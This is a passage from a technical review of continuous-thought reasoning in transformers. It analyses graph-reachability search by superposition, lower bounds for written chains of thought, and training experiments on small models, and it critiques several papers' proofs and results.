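
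A model could still use the prompt and the whole series of thoughts to work out a route. E is in thought 2 but not in thought 1, so some edge must lead to E from a node in thought 1, and the prompt lists C→E. C is in thought 1 but not in thought 0, and the prompt lists A→C. This gives a shortest path and takes one backward step per edge. The hand-built network can't do this, because its second-layer head doesn't attend to earlier thoughts.

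A plain sum also does not preserve which facts belong together. Suppose the edges have lengths, and the search has reached B at a distance of 3 and C at a distance of 5. The sum $u_B+u_3+u_C+u_5$ would be the same if B were at distance 5 and C at distance 3. The network could give each pair of node and distance its own direction, but 20 nodes and 50 possible distances would then need 1,000 directions instead of 70.

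Reachability suits this kind of memory because routes that meet at a node merge into one entry. However many routes a graph of $n$ nodes has, a thought never holds more than $n$ entries. In many other problems, each partial solution depends on its whole history, so none of them merge. With three choices at each step, a thought that keeps every partial solution contains $1+3+9+27=40$ of them after three steps. That is twice the limit of about 20 for a 768-entry vector when any of 50,000 tokens might be present.

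### Steps saved, and the missing lower bound

Each continuous thought advances every branch by one edge, so the search takes $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter. The best construction Zhu and colleagues knew of for a model that has a fixed number of layers and writes out its steps takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of vertices. A directed graph can have about $n^2$ edges, so this is roughly the number of steps needed to write out every edge as a breadth-first search reaches it.

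The comparison of $D$ steps with $n^2$ is for the worst case, and written reasoning takes fewer steps on ordinary graphs. The puzzles in Zhu and colleagues' experiments average 23 nodes and 36 edges, so listing each edge once takes about 36 steps, not $23^2=529$. On a graph that is a single line, $D$ is $n-1$ and writing down each node also takes $n-1$ steps, so continuous thoughts save nothing. They save the most steps on shallow graphs that branch widely.

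A bigger weakness is that $n^2$ is only an upper bound. Written reasoning can succeed in that many steps but may need fewer. A model that always picked the right branch would write at most $D$ nodes. To prove that written reasoning needs more than $D$ steps, one would have to rule out every method of choosing the right branch. Zhu and colleagues leave this open.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds of this kind for a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends only to the single position with the highest score. For four tasks, including reachability, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input, and this bound is nearly the best possible.

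The argument is easiest to follow for parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head attends to fixed positions, and each vector in the network then depends on only a few of the free bits. Each written token also depends on only a few free bits, and the proof fixes those too. If the chain of written tokens is much shorter than the input, the model's answer is then determined while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so no chain that short can compute it correctly for every input.

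The proof of the bound assumes that each attention head attends to only one position, but Zhu and colleagues' network spreads attention over several. At thought 1 of the seven-node example, five edges match and receive equal attention, whereas a head limited to one position would attend to only one of them. The bound therefore doesn't show that continuous thoughts beat written ones. Showing that would require both results to hold for the same kind of attention.

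The known lower bound is much weaker for a model closer to Zhu and colleagues', in which a head can split its attention equally among tied positions. For this model, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the number of written steps must grow faster than $\log n$ on arbitrary graphs, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. At most about $n^2$ written steps are needed. Continuous thoughts need up to $n-1$ steps on the same graphs, since a graph's diameter can be that large. The ranges overlap, so these bounds don't show which method is faster in the worst case.

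### More layers instead of more thoughts

A model with enough layers can also solve reachability without intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers are enough for graphs of $n$ nodes. A 32-layer model, a common depth for models with 7 billion parameters, could handle up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer model up to about 2 billion. Their network repeats the same small block of layers, so a larger graph needs more repetitions but no new parameters.

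A logarithmic number of rounds typically comes from doubling the path length covered in each round. If a network has computed which pairs of nodes are at most four steps apart, it can join two such pairs at a shared midpoint to find which are at most eight steps apart. Starting from single edges, seven rounds cover paths of up to 128 steps. But doubling requires the set of nodes reachable from every midpoint, which means a table of all pairs of nodes. A thought that holds only the nodes reachable from A is one row of that table, so it can advance only one edge at a time.

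Which approach needs fewer sequential layers depends on the graph. With $D$ thoughts and a final pass for the answer, Zhu and colleagues' network applies $2(D+1)$ layers in sequence. For a graph with 23 nodes and a diameter of 4, that is 10 layers, compared with 28 from Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. For a graph with 128 nodes and a diameter of 100, Zhu and colleagues' network applies 202 layers, compared with 32 from the formula.

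*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) connects transformers to a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. In that model, every known method for deciding connectivity in sparse graphs takes a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and computer scientists conjecture that no method can do better on such graphs in general.

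A model with 32 layers has enough depth to solve a 23-node puzzle in one pass, so a correct answer after several continuous thoughts doesn't show that the model used those thoughts to search. However, training may not find a one-pass solution.

### Size against depth

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two kinds of reasoning on general computations, represented as graphs. Each node is an operation, and each edge carries a result to the next operation. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions but only six rounds. A written chain can record one result per step, so the paper's construction for it takes a number of steps proportional to the size. The construction for continuous thoughts computes a whole round at once, so its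 number of steps is proportional to the depth.

They turn this into a separation using circuits. $\mathsf{TC}^k$ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates arranged in about $\log^k n$ layers, where a gate may check whether enough of its inputs are on. For $k\ge1$, Xu and Sato prove that

$$\text{continuous}[\log^k n\text{ steps}]=\mathsf{TC}^k,\qquad \text{written}[\log^k n\text{ steps}]\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}.$$

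The difference comes from how much information a step can carry. If the vocabulary has a fixed size, there are only polynomially many possible chains of $\log n$ tokens. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which each token follows correctly from those before it, so $\log n$ written steps add no power beyond that of such a circuit. A vector with polynomially many entries has exponentially many possible values, too many for the circuit to check this way.

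This result partly answers the question that Zhu and colleagues left open. Reachability is in $\mathsf{TC}^1$, so about $\log n$ continuous thoughts can solve it, while about $\log n$ written steps can't unless reachability is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which complexity theorists doubt. Both claims apply to the same kind of model, but the gap is still much smaller than the one between $D$ and $n^2$, because the result shows only that written reasoning needs more than a logarithmic number of steps.

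The thoughts in this theorem are also far larger than those in Zhu and colleagues' construction. Xu and Sato reserve separate vector entries for each operation's result, so the width grows with the size of the computation. For reachability by doubling, a simple circuit checks every pair of nodes with every midpoint. With 23 nodes, that makes 12,167 checks per round, or about 61,000 over five rounds, each with its own place in the vector. They also allow a different model for every input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the weights. Their theorem reduces the number of steps by using a wider vector, and it doesn't show that a vector of ordinary size could make the same saving.

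In their experiments, they represented latent reasoning with looped transformers instead of Coconut because they found looped transformers easier to train. A looped transformer feeds the vectors at all positions back through the same layers, so its memory is the whole sequence rather than a single thought. The models had to decide whether two nodes in a 32-node graph were connected.

| Looped passes | Accuracy (%) | Written steps | Accuracy (%) |
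|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.8 | 8 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 95.8 | 16 | 81.4 |
| 6 | 99.0 | 32 | 88.2 |
| 8 | 99.0 | 64 | 100.0 |

The looped model needs far fewer passes, as the theory predicts, but the comparison favours it in one respect. Xu and Sato trained the written model on the record of a breadth-first search that lists edges one by one. To shorten the chains, they either kept only some of the steps or removed steps gradually during training, and they report whichever did better. The low scores at 8 and 16 steps therefore reflect how well a model copes with a shortened version of one algorithm, and a different written method might need fewer steps. The graphs were also undirected, which in theory makes connectivity easier than in the directed graphs that Zhu and colleagues study. On another task, counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, 64 written steps reached 94.8 per cent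 and eight looped passes reached 90.7.

### What written chains gain from chance

Unlike a deterministic vector, a written chain can include random choices, because the model can sample each token and build on it in later steps. A continuous thought is a fixed function of the input, so running the model again on the same input gives the same thought.

Random sampling helps with counting problems that are too large to solve exactly. Xu and Sato give the example of a logical formula made of several clauses, where satisfying any one clause makes the formula true. Counting the assignments that make it true is hard, but a program can estimate the number well by drawing assignments at random and checking them, and a written chain can carry out this procedure. Xu and Sato prove that there is a counting problem for which written chains of polynomial length can, with high probability, give estimates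 as accurate as required, while deterministic latent reasoning of polynomial length can't.

The proof assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised method of approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Xu and Sato call this a standard assumption, but it is less well supported than the one about circuits. Many complexity theorists expect that efficient algorithms can do without randomness, a conjecture known as P = BPP. A slightly stronger form of this conjecture would make the assumption false, because a deterministic program could then test successive guesses at the count until it found a close one. Nobody knows of an efficient deterministic method for the formulas above, but nobody has proved that none exists.

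The limit also comes from the method, not from vectors in general. A designer could add random noise to a continuous thought, or sample a few tokens between thoughts, and the theorem would no longer apply.

In the experiments, the written model came closer to the correct count and spread its samples more evenly over the valid colourings of graphs with three nodes and five colours. Xu and Sato trained the written model on the full history of the random procedure and the looped model only on the final colouring, so the two differed in their training data as well as in whether they could sample.

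### Certainty and exact execution

Coconut did better than written reasoning on ProsQA but worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) argues that both results have the same cause. A model that commits less firmly to one next step explores better, but errors build up and make its calculations less reliable. The paper measures commitment by the probability of the most likely next token, called the Symbolic Index, $\mathcal I_S$.

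Zou and colleagues prove that commitment protects against noise. The gap between the two highest logits is at least $\log\frac{\mathcal I_S}{1-\mathcal I_S}$, which is 4.6 when the top token has a probability of 0.99 and 0.4 when it has 0.6. The theorem is correct, but they go on to treat 0.4 as the actual gap in the second case, when it is only a minimum. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over 40 tokens, each has a probability of 0.01 and the gap is 4.1. When the top token's probability is below 0.5, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, and they report probabilities in that range for the mathematics problem they plot.

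A companion theorem bounds how much exploration a model loses by committing to one option. Exploration here means how close the next-token probabilities are to an even split among the valid options, calculated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The printed bound is wrong. For example, if one of ten options has probability 0.5 and the others share the rest equally, the printed formula gives a minimum divergence of 0.51, but the actual divergence is 0.37. The proof in the appendix arrives at a different formula, which gives the correct value and still rises with certainty. The corrected result is nearly true by definition, since a distribution that favours one option is not an even split.

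An even split also doesn't show that a model is exploring, since a model that can't tell the options apart produces one too. The claim that written reasoning explores poorly depends largely on how Zou and colleagues model each written step, as a sharply peaked distribution whose peak they then let grow without limit. For continuous thoughts, they assume conditions that keep the top probability below a fixed level. The last line of their proof for continuous thoughts reverses an inequality when there are more than two options, although a slightly weaker bound still holds.

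Their account of errors is more useful. Picking a token throws away any small disturbance that didn't change the choice, so the next step starts clean. A continuous thought passes the disturbance on. If each step can stretch a disturbance by at most a factor $L$ and adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ entries, the expected squared error after $M$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|E_M\|^2\;\le\;d\sigma^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\qquad(L\neq1).$$

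Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but their proof gives only the upper limit shown here. Errors can build up more slowly, as in Zhu and colleagues' network, where a filter removes small errors at each step, much as picking a token does. A network can therefore correct small errors without writing out its steps, but experiments are needed to find out whether training teaches it to do so.

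Zou and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 by adding random noise. The model that writes out its steps kept its accuracy at first and then dropped sharply, while the model with continuous thoughts lost accuracy from the start, more on GSM8K than on ProsQA. But they added noise to every continuous thought, which later steps then read, whereas in the model with written steps they added it to the last hidden state, just before the choice of token that would discard it. A fairer test would also disturb what the model with written steps carries forward, such as the embeddings of the tokens it has chosen.

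They also claim that a staged curriculum is necessary. They prove that a model that learns only from thoughts encoding a shortcut ends up reproducing the shortcut. This explains how training can go wrong, but it doesn't rule out using other kinds of guidance instead of a curriculum, such as the teacher whose hidden states CODI learns to match.

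## A mathematical analysis of why training on single paths can produce a superposition

A staged curriculum trains the model on one correct path per problem. For the seven-node graph with E as the answer, that path is A, C, E, and B and D never appear in the training targets. A model that learned only to reproduce such paths would put C alone in thought 1 and E alone in thought 2. But the small models in *Reasoning by Superposition* also gave weight to other nodes on the frontier. Zhu and colleagues left the explanation to future work and proposed one four months later in *Emergence of Superposition*.

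In their explanation, looking ahead is hard to learn. To choose C over B after A, a model has to follow the graph as far as the candidates, and even a 12-layer transformer had struggled to predict shortest paths of three or four steps. Finding the nodes one edge away takes a single attention step. A model that can do only this can't tell the labelled node from the others, so it does best by spreading its prediction over all of them. A continuous thought then carries that spread into the next step.

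### A second layer with one adjustable number

To prove this, Zhu and colleagues simplify the network. They assume that the first layer already copies each edge's source and target to its marker, and they study only the attention in the second layer, without a feed-forward layer after it. They also use linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score instead of passing the scores through softmax.

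Suppose the current thought contains the $K$ nodes of the reachable set $\mathcal V_c$, each with weight $\lambda=1/\sqrt K$. An edge $s\to t$ gets a score of $\lambda\mu_s$ if $s$ is in the thought and zero otherwise, and the layer adds the embedding of $t$ multiplied by that score. The index-matching logit $\mu_s$ sets how strongly the model attends to the edges leaving $s$ when $s$ is in the thought.

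Every $\mu_s$ starts at zero. The loss is an average over all possible relabellings of the graph's nodes, so training treats every node alike and the values stay equal. That leaves a single number, $\mu$, to learn. The weight of node $v$ in the output is

$$\xi_v=\lambda\big(\mathbf 1[v\in\mathcal V_c]+\mu\,d_v\big),$$

where $d_v$ is the number of edges that lead to $v$ from nodes in the thought. Because the embeddings are orthonormal, $\xi_v$ is also the logit of $v$ when the model has to name a node. The loss acts on the logits, and through them it shapes the next thought.

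The analysis compares two losses. In the one-target loss, which matches Coconut's training, $p$ is the next node on the given path:

$$\ell_{\text{one}}=-\log\frac{e^{\xi_p}}{\sum_{v}e^{\xi_v}},\qquad \ell_{\text{any}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_{c+1}}e^{\xi_v}}{\sum_{v}e^{\xi_v}}.$$

The any-node loss depends only on the total probability of the nodes that the search can reach within $c+1$ steps. A model can therefore minimize it by putting all the probability on one of them.

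### Why μ can stop rising

Zhu and colleagues model training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under the one-target loss, with learning rate $\alpha$ and $n$ nodes,

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt K}\big(d_p-F(\mu)\big),\qquad F(\mu)=\frac{\sum_{v}d_v\,e^{\xi_v}}{\sum_{v}e^{\xi_v}}.$$

Raising $\mu$ lifts each node's logit in proportion to its incoming edges from the thought. The target's lift is proportional to $d_p$, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of $d_v$ over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probability for each. Training therefore raises $\mu$ as long as $d_p$ exceeds $F(\mu)$. But a higher $\mu$ also moves probability towards the nodes with the most incoming edges, which raises $F(\mu)$.

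The theorem follows because $F$ always increases with $\mu$ and approaches $d_{\max}$, the largest value of $d_v$, without reaching it. If $d_p<d_{\max}$, then $F(\mu)=d_p$ at exactly one finite value of $\mu$, and $\mu$ moves steadily towards that value and stays there. If $d_p=d_{\max}$, $F(\mu)$ always stays below $d_p$, and $\mu$ grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of training time.

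Under the any-node loss, $\mu$ always grows without limit. Raising it moves probability from unreached nodes, whose logits stay at zero, to reached ones, so the loss can always fall further. The proof gives the lower bound

$$\mu(t)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt K}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\alpha t}{n^3e^2}\Big).$$

### The seven-node graph at the second step

At the second step, the thought contains A, B and C, so $K=3$ and $\lambda=0.577$. D has two incoming edges from these nodes. B, C and E have one each, and A, F and G have none. At the start of training,

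$$F(0)=\frac{2e^{0.577}+2+1}{3e^{0.577}+4}\approx0.70.$$

If the target is E, then $d_p=1$, which is more than 0.70, so $\mu$ rises. The condition $F(\mu)=1$ simplifies to $e^{2\lambda\mu}=e^{\lambda}+2$, which gives $\mu\approx1.15$. The table shows the weights at that value and the probabilities at three values of $\mu$.

| Node | Incoming edges from A, B and C | Weight at μ = 1.15 | Probability at μ = 0 | At μ = 1.15 | At μ = 5 |
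|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.58 | 19% | 11% | 0.4% |
| B | 1 | 1.24 | 19% | 21% | 8% |
| C | 1 | 1.24 | 19% | 21% | 8% |
| D | 2 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 79% |
| E | 1 | 0.67 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 11% | 6% | 0.2% |
| G | 0 | 0 | 11% | 6% | 0.2% |

Although D was never the target, it ends up with twice E's weight because the layer can't raise E without raising D twice as much. Training stops at the value of $\mu$ that maximizes E's probability, which rises only from 10.7 to 11.8 per cent. The result is a superposition of all five reachable nodes because the layer is too simple to single out the answer.

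If the target is D instead, then $d_p=d_{\max}=2$ and $\mu$ grows without limit, so the same graph gives opposite results for different paths. The theorem covers one graph and one path, along with their relabellings, but a real training set mixes many. A shared $\mu$ follows a weighted average of $d_p-F(\mu)$ over the examples, with positive weights. For large $\mu$, that average is negative if any example has a target that isn't the best-connected node, so $\mu$ normally settles at a finite value on mixed data. With an equal mix of targets D and E, $\mu$ settles at about 3.2, and it would do the same under the May 2025 training variant that picks a random frontier node as the target.

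$\mu$ can also settle at a negative value, if $F(0)$ is larger than $d_p$. For example, a graph might have six nodes that all point to one another, a seventh reachable by a single edge, and an eighth out of reach. If the search has reached all six and the target is the seventh, $F(0)$ is about 4.2 and $d_p$ is 1. Training would push $\mu$ below zero, and the layer would subtract the new node instead of adding it. For a target with one incoming edge, this requires the reached nodes to have roughly as many outgoing edges as the graph has nodes.

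### What a very large μ would do

A second theorem describes how a trained layer extends a thought. If the current thought is any sum $\sum_u\lambda_u u_u$ with positive weights on the nodes in $\mathcal V_c$ and zero on the rest, the weight of node $v$ in the next thought is

$$\beta_v=\lambda_v+\mu\sum_{u\to v}\lambda_u .$$

The first term carries over what the thought already contained, and the second adds the targets of matching edges. For every $\mu>0$, the nodes with positive weight are exactly those in $\mathcal V_{c+1}$. This result holds for any directed graph, including graphs that were not in the training data. At $\mu=0$, the thought gains no new nodes.

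Zhu and colleagues argue that $\mu$ also has to stay finite, so that nodes with many incoming edges, such as D, don't crowd out the rest. The number of incoming edges is a poor reason to prefer a node. In this example, the answer is E, not D.

Their expansion theorem doesn't support this part of the argument, because it holds for arbitrarily large $\mu$. Under linear attention, D's weight is twice E's at every positive $\mu$. As $\mu$ grows, the thought, scaled to length one, approaches a sum of D with weight 0.76 and B, C and E with weight 0.38 each, so it still contains all the alternatives. They disappear only from the predicted probabilities, where softmax turns a growing difference in logits into near certainty.

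The argument is more convincing for softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use and which Zhu and colleagues mention in making the argument. Suppose D and E each had an outgoing edge, and softmax attention scored each edge by $\mu$ times its source's weight in that same thought. With $\mu=1$, the edge from D would get about 1.5 times as much attention as the edge from E. With $\mu=10$, it would get about 44 times as much, and E's branch would soon fade. The theorem about where $\mu$ settles doesn't cover softmax attention.

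Earlier studies of transformers trained on discrete tokens found attention logits that grow without limit, and the gradient formula suggests why. When a step is written as a discrete token, the input contains one node, and each of its children has exactly one incoming edge from it. The target therefore ties with every other child, and $\mu$ diverges. This growth is harmless because it separates the children from the other nodes without favouring any child. Children can differ in their number of incoming edges only when the input contains several nodes, so in this model $\mu$ stays finite only if the input is already a mixture.

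### Learning to read out the answer

Once the thoughts contain the reachable nodes, the model has to learn to choose between the candidates. Zhu and colleagues treat the thoughts as fixed at this stage and study two numbers. One, $\mu_A$, scales the last thought as it enters the answer marker's vector. The other, $\mu_R$, is the boost that both candidates receive. The logit of node $v$ is

$$\xi_v=\mu_A\lambda_v+\mu_R\,\mathbf 1[v\text{ is a candidate}],$$

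where $\lambda_v$ is now the weight of $v$ in the last thought. As in the hand-built network, only the reachable candidate gets both terms, but the balance between them matters. If $\mu_R$ is too small, a heavily weighted node such as D can beat E. If $\mu_A$ is too small, G comes close to E, because both candidates get the same boost.

The theorem says that both numbers grow without limit and that their ratio approaches

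$$\frac{\mu_R}{\mu_A}\to\lambda_\star+\Delta,$$

where $\lambda_\star$ is the smallest weight that any reachable candidate has in the training set, and $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which another reached node outweighs the reachable candidate. This ratio gives the answer the widest possible margin over its closest competitors, a known tendency of gradient training on data that a linear rule can separate.

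For the seven-node graph at $\mu=1.15$, scaling the thought to length one gives D a weight of 0.56 and E 0.28. If this were the only training example, $\lambda_\star$ and $\Delta$ would both be 0.28 and the ratio would be 0.56. With $\mu_A=1$, E scores 0.84 and D and G each score 0.56, so E beats both by 0.28. On a new graph, the probability of the right answer approaches one as training continues, as long as no reached node outweighs the reachable candidate by more than $\Delta$.

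### The check on a trained model

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch, with vectors of 768 entries and eight attention heads. They used 14,785 training problems and 419 test problems from ProsQA, whose solutions averaged 3.5 steps. They shuffled the node labels at random, which made the nodes interchangeable, as the theory assumes. Training took 150 epochs (passes through the data) in stage one and 25 in each later stage, for 350 in total. The model answered 96.2 per cent of the test problems correctly.

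A trained network has no single parameter $\mu$, so the experiments used a substitute from the second layer: the attention logit on edges that leave the frontier, minus the logit on other edges. In stage one, this gap rose steadily and levelled off near 60 after about 125 epochs. In stage two, the model needed far fewer epochs to develop a gap for the second thought. The gap also appeared for the third and fourth thoughts, although training had so far covered only two. That fits the expansion formula, which uses the same $\mu$ at every step.

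They then trained a second model with a version of the any-node loss that counts only new frontier nodes as correct, because a model could satisfy the original loss by always predicting the start node. For the first thought, the gap grew much faster and had not levelled off after 150 epochs. The two models differed less at the third and fourth thoughts.

The contrast between the losses looks like the theory's, but the theory may not apply to the step where the contrast was clearest. When a model generates its first thought, the search has reached only the start node. Every child of the start node has exactly one incoming edge from a reached node, so the target ties for best-connected and $\mu$ should grow without limit under the one-target loss too. Since all the children have equal logits, the formulas even give the same growth under both losses in the experiment. Something outside the theory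 would have to explain why one gap levelled off and the other didn't.

The experiment's step numbering could also mean that the measurement for the first thought concerns edges leaving the start node's children. Incoming edges can differ at that point, so the theorem could then explain both curves. However, in the May 2025 experiments, Zhu and colleagues reported identical attention at step 1 for edges from all reached nodes and edges from the frontier, as one would expect if the search had reached only the start node.

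The size of the gap is a separate problem for the idea that a moderate $\mu$ preserves alternatives. In a single softmax head, a gap of 60 would give a frontier edge about $10^{26}$ times as much attention as another edge. Even if 60 were a total over eight heads, the average gap of 7.5 would mean a factor of about 1,800. Such a gap shows that the model has learned to find the frontier. Whether it keeps several branches depends on how evenly it spreads attention across the frontier edges, which this measurement doesn't capture.

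Continued growth did not hurt performance either. The model trained on the frontier version of the any-node loss scored 99.0 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for the one-target model. The difference may be due to chance, since another one-target run with the same main settings scored 98.8 per cent.

The readout measurements only partly agree with the theory. Both $\mu_A$ and $\mu_R$, measured through attention, rose when the final stage began, and test accuracy jumped from near chance to a high level. But both levelled off after about five epochs, whereas in the theorem they grow without bound. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the continuous thoughts keep changing during this stage, while the theorem assumes they are fixed. The mechanism that raised the candidates' logits also varied between runs. In some, the reasoning marker collected the candidates, as in the theory.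 In others, the answer marker attended to them directly, or the continuous thoughts copied them.

Success also depended on training choices that the theory leaves out. With the other settings unchanged, halving the vectors to 384 entries cut accuracy to 62.0 per cent, and doubling the learning rate cut it to 58.1 per cent. A 12-layer model reached only 67.4 per cent, but a lower learning rate and 400 epochs of stage one raised its accuracy to 99.6 per cent. In a four-layer model, the first layer copied edges to their markers, and reachable nodes stood out in the hidden states from the second layer on.

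### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory assumes that the first layer already copies edges correctly. Other researchers have shown that training can produce this kind of copying, and the attention patterns in the trained models are consistent with it. But the theorems don't show that a single training run would learn both copying and search. If copying is incomplete, some edges are missing from the markers, and the second layer gets a different training signal from the one the theory assumes.

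Treating all nodes alike reduces the attention matrix to two numbers: $\mu$, for edges whose source is in the thought, and a background value for all other pairs of nodes. Zhu and colleagues set the background value to zero, arguing that only the difference matters. That is true of softmax, whose output doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. But under linear attention, a positive background value would add the targets of edges that don't match, including G. The trained model gave such edges nonzero logits, which is why the experiment measured a difference. Real words are also less interchangeable than shuffled node labels, since a pretrained model already associates some of them with each other.

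The analysis of each stage also assumes that the previous thought is a correct superposition with equal weights. Without the hand-built network's filter, the simplified layer produces unequal weights, which range from 0.58 to 1.33 before normalisation at $\mu=1.15$. We can repair this gap fairly easily by counting each incoming edge by the weight of its source instead of as one. The same calculation then shows that $\mu$ stays finite whenever some node has a higher weighted count than the target. A missing node is a more serious problem, because the layer can't add E to thought 2 if thought 1 lacks C. The theorems don't cover how training would correct this.

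Gu and Fu relax several of these assumptions. They analyse softmax attention followed by a feed-forward layer, prove that training leads the model to treat nodes symmetrically instead of assuming this, and argue that the result still holds when embeddings overlap slightly. They still assume that the first layer copies correctly. They also study graphs whose branches almost never merge, so the differences in incoming edges that keep $\mu$ finite hardly arise.

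Gu and Fu also train on much more information than a single path provides. One loss compares every thought with the equal-weight sum of all reachable nodes, and another compares the thought's predictions with an even split over those nodes. Unlike the any-node loss, both penalise a thought that holds only one node. When Gu and Fu applied the target only to the last thought, the signal reaching the earlier steps shrank as the graph branched more, and training stalled. On 50-node graphs with three steps, the cosine similarity between the last thought and the ideal sum (1 for a perfect match) was about 0.7 with targets at every step and about 0.36 with a target only at the end. This shows that gradient training can find the superposition when the targets describe it, which is an easier problem than the one Coconut's curriculum poses.

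*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer trained by gradient flow can learn depth-first search with written steps, and that the trained model works on graphs it hasn't seen. The training data also treat all nodes alike, but they show the whole search, including dead ends. Zhu and colleagues' examples contain only the successful path, and the other branches enter the thought because the layer can't rule them out.

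## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

The mechanism is easiest to look for in small transformers trained only on graph puzzles. Every node is a single token, the experimenter knows which nodes are on the frontier at each step, and the network has no earlier training on text, which could bias it towards a single word.

### Two layers against twelve

In the same paper as the hand-built network, Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model with eight attention heads and vectors of 768 entries on ProsQA problems whose solutions take three or four steps. Training lasted 300 epochs, 25 for each stage of the curriculum, with some examples from earlier stages mixed in.

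The model solved nearly all the test problems. A two-layer model that wrote out its steps solved about 75 per cent, and so did one that answered with no intermediate steps. A 12-layer model with written steps reached 83 per cent.

A model that reliably answered half the problems and guessed the rest would also score 75 per cent, so many of these puzzles may not need a step-by-step search. The written baseline was also at a disadvantage because it learned from single correct paths. It had to choose the right branch at the first step and, unlike the models that Ma and Sojoudi analysed, was not trained to backtrack from a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that continuous thoughts outperform writing out a single path, but it does not show that they outperform a written search with backtracking.

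### Which nodes stand out in a thought

In the first layer, each edge marker put nearly all its attention on the edge's source and target, as in the hand-built network. For the second layer, Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention each edge received while the model produced a thought. They summed the attention across the eight heads, so the figures can exceed one. "Optimal" edges are the frontier edges on the solution path.

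| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At step 2, a frontier edge gets about 30 times as much attention as an edge the search has not reached. But attention to frontier edges varies widely at that step, with a standard deviation of 0.96, almost as large as the mean.

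They also took the inner product of each thought with every node's embedding. These are averages over three training runs, which agreed closely:

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| All reached | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

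This meets the first of the three tests, that several candidates are readable from the vector, at least for the early thoughts. The later thoughts are less clear because the frontier average includes the optimal node. If every problem had four frontier nodes, one of them optimal, the other three would average 1.8 in thought 2, 0.7 in thought 3 and −0.1 in thought 4, where they would be no easier to find than unreached nodes. With six frontier nodes, the other five would average 2.1, 1.2 and 0.8. In both cases the model narrows its search as it goes, which the hand-built network never does.

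The trained thoughts also drop nodes that the search has already passed. Thought 1 covers the start node and its children. The averages in the table imply a score of about 0.5 for the start node if it has two children, and about −1.0 if it has three. The trained vector is therefore closer to a frontier than to the full reachable set in the theorem. It can drop earlier nodes without losing the answer because, in training, the model answers after exactly as many thoughts as the solution has steps, so the answer is always on the current frontier.

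The preference for optimal nodes is harder to explain. In the hand-built network, the thoughts do not depend on which candidates appear in the question. In the trained network, the node on the solution path already scores higher than competing nodes in thought 1, two or three steps before the search reaches the answer. Either the model works backwards from the candidates, or nodes on solution paths differ in some way that the model can detect, such as their number of edges. One could test this by keeping the graph fixed and replacing the reachable candidate with another node at the same distance on a different branch. If the model works backwards, its preference should move to the new branch.

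Zhu and colleagues suspected that the curriculum caused the preference, since its labels always come from the solution path, so they trained a variant in which the label at each stage was a random node from the frontier. This model also solved the task almost perfectly, and it still favoured optimal nodes. Its intermediate labels can't explain the preference, but training on the final answer could. That training also adjusts the thoughts that lead to the answer, and extra weight on the right branch makes the answer easier to read out.

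The variant with random labels is weaker evidence that superposition emerges without being trained for. Averaged over many labels, its loss is the same as a loss whose target is an even split over the frontier, so it directly trains the model to spread across the frontier. Only the original curriculum, which gives one path per problem, has no such target.

### Deleting the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vocabulary of 40 tokens and models of 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. They converted each thought into probabilities over the nodes and sorted these into four groups: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer, and everything else. In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the largest share at the intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours kept a significant part. First training the model to write out its steps, one node at a time,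 put slightly more weight on the correct node but did not remove the alternatives.

They then deleted the thoughts. The two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

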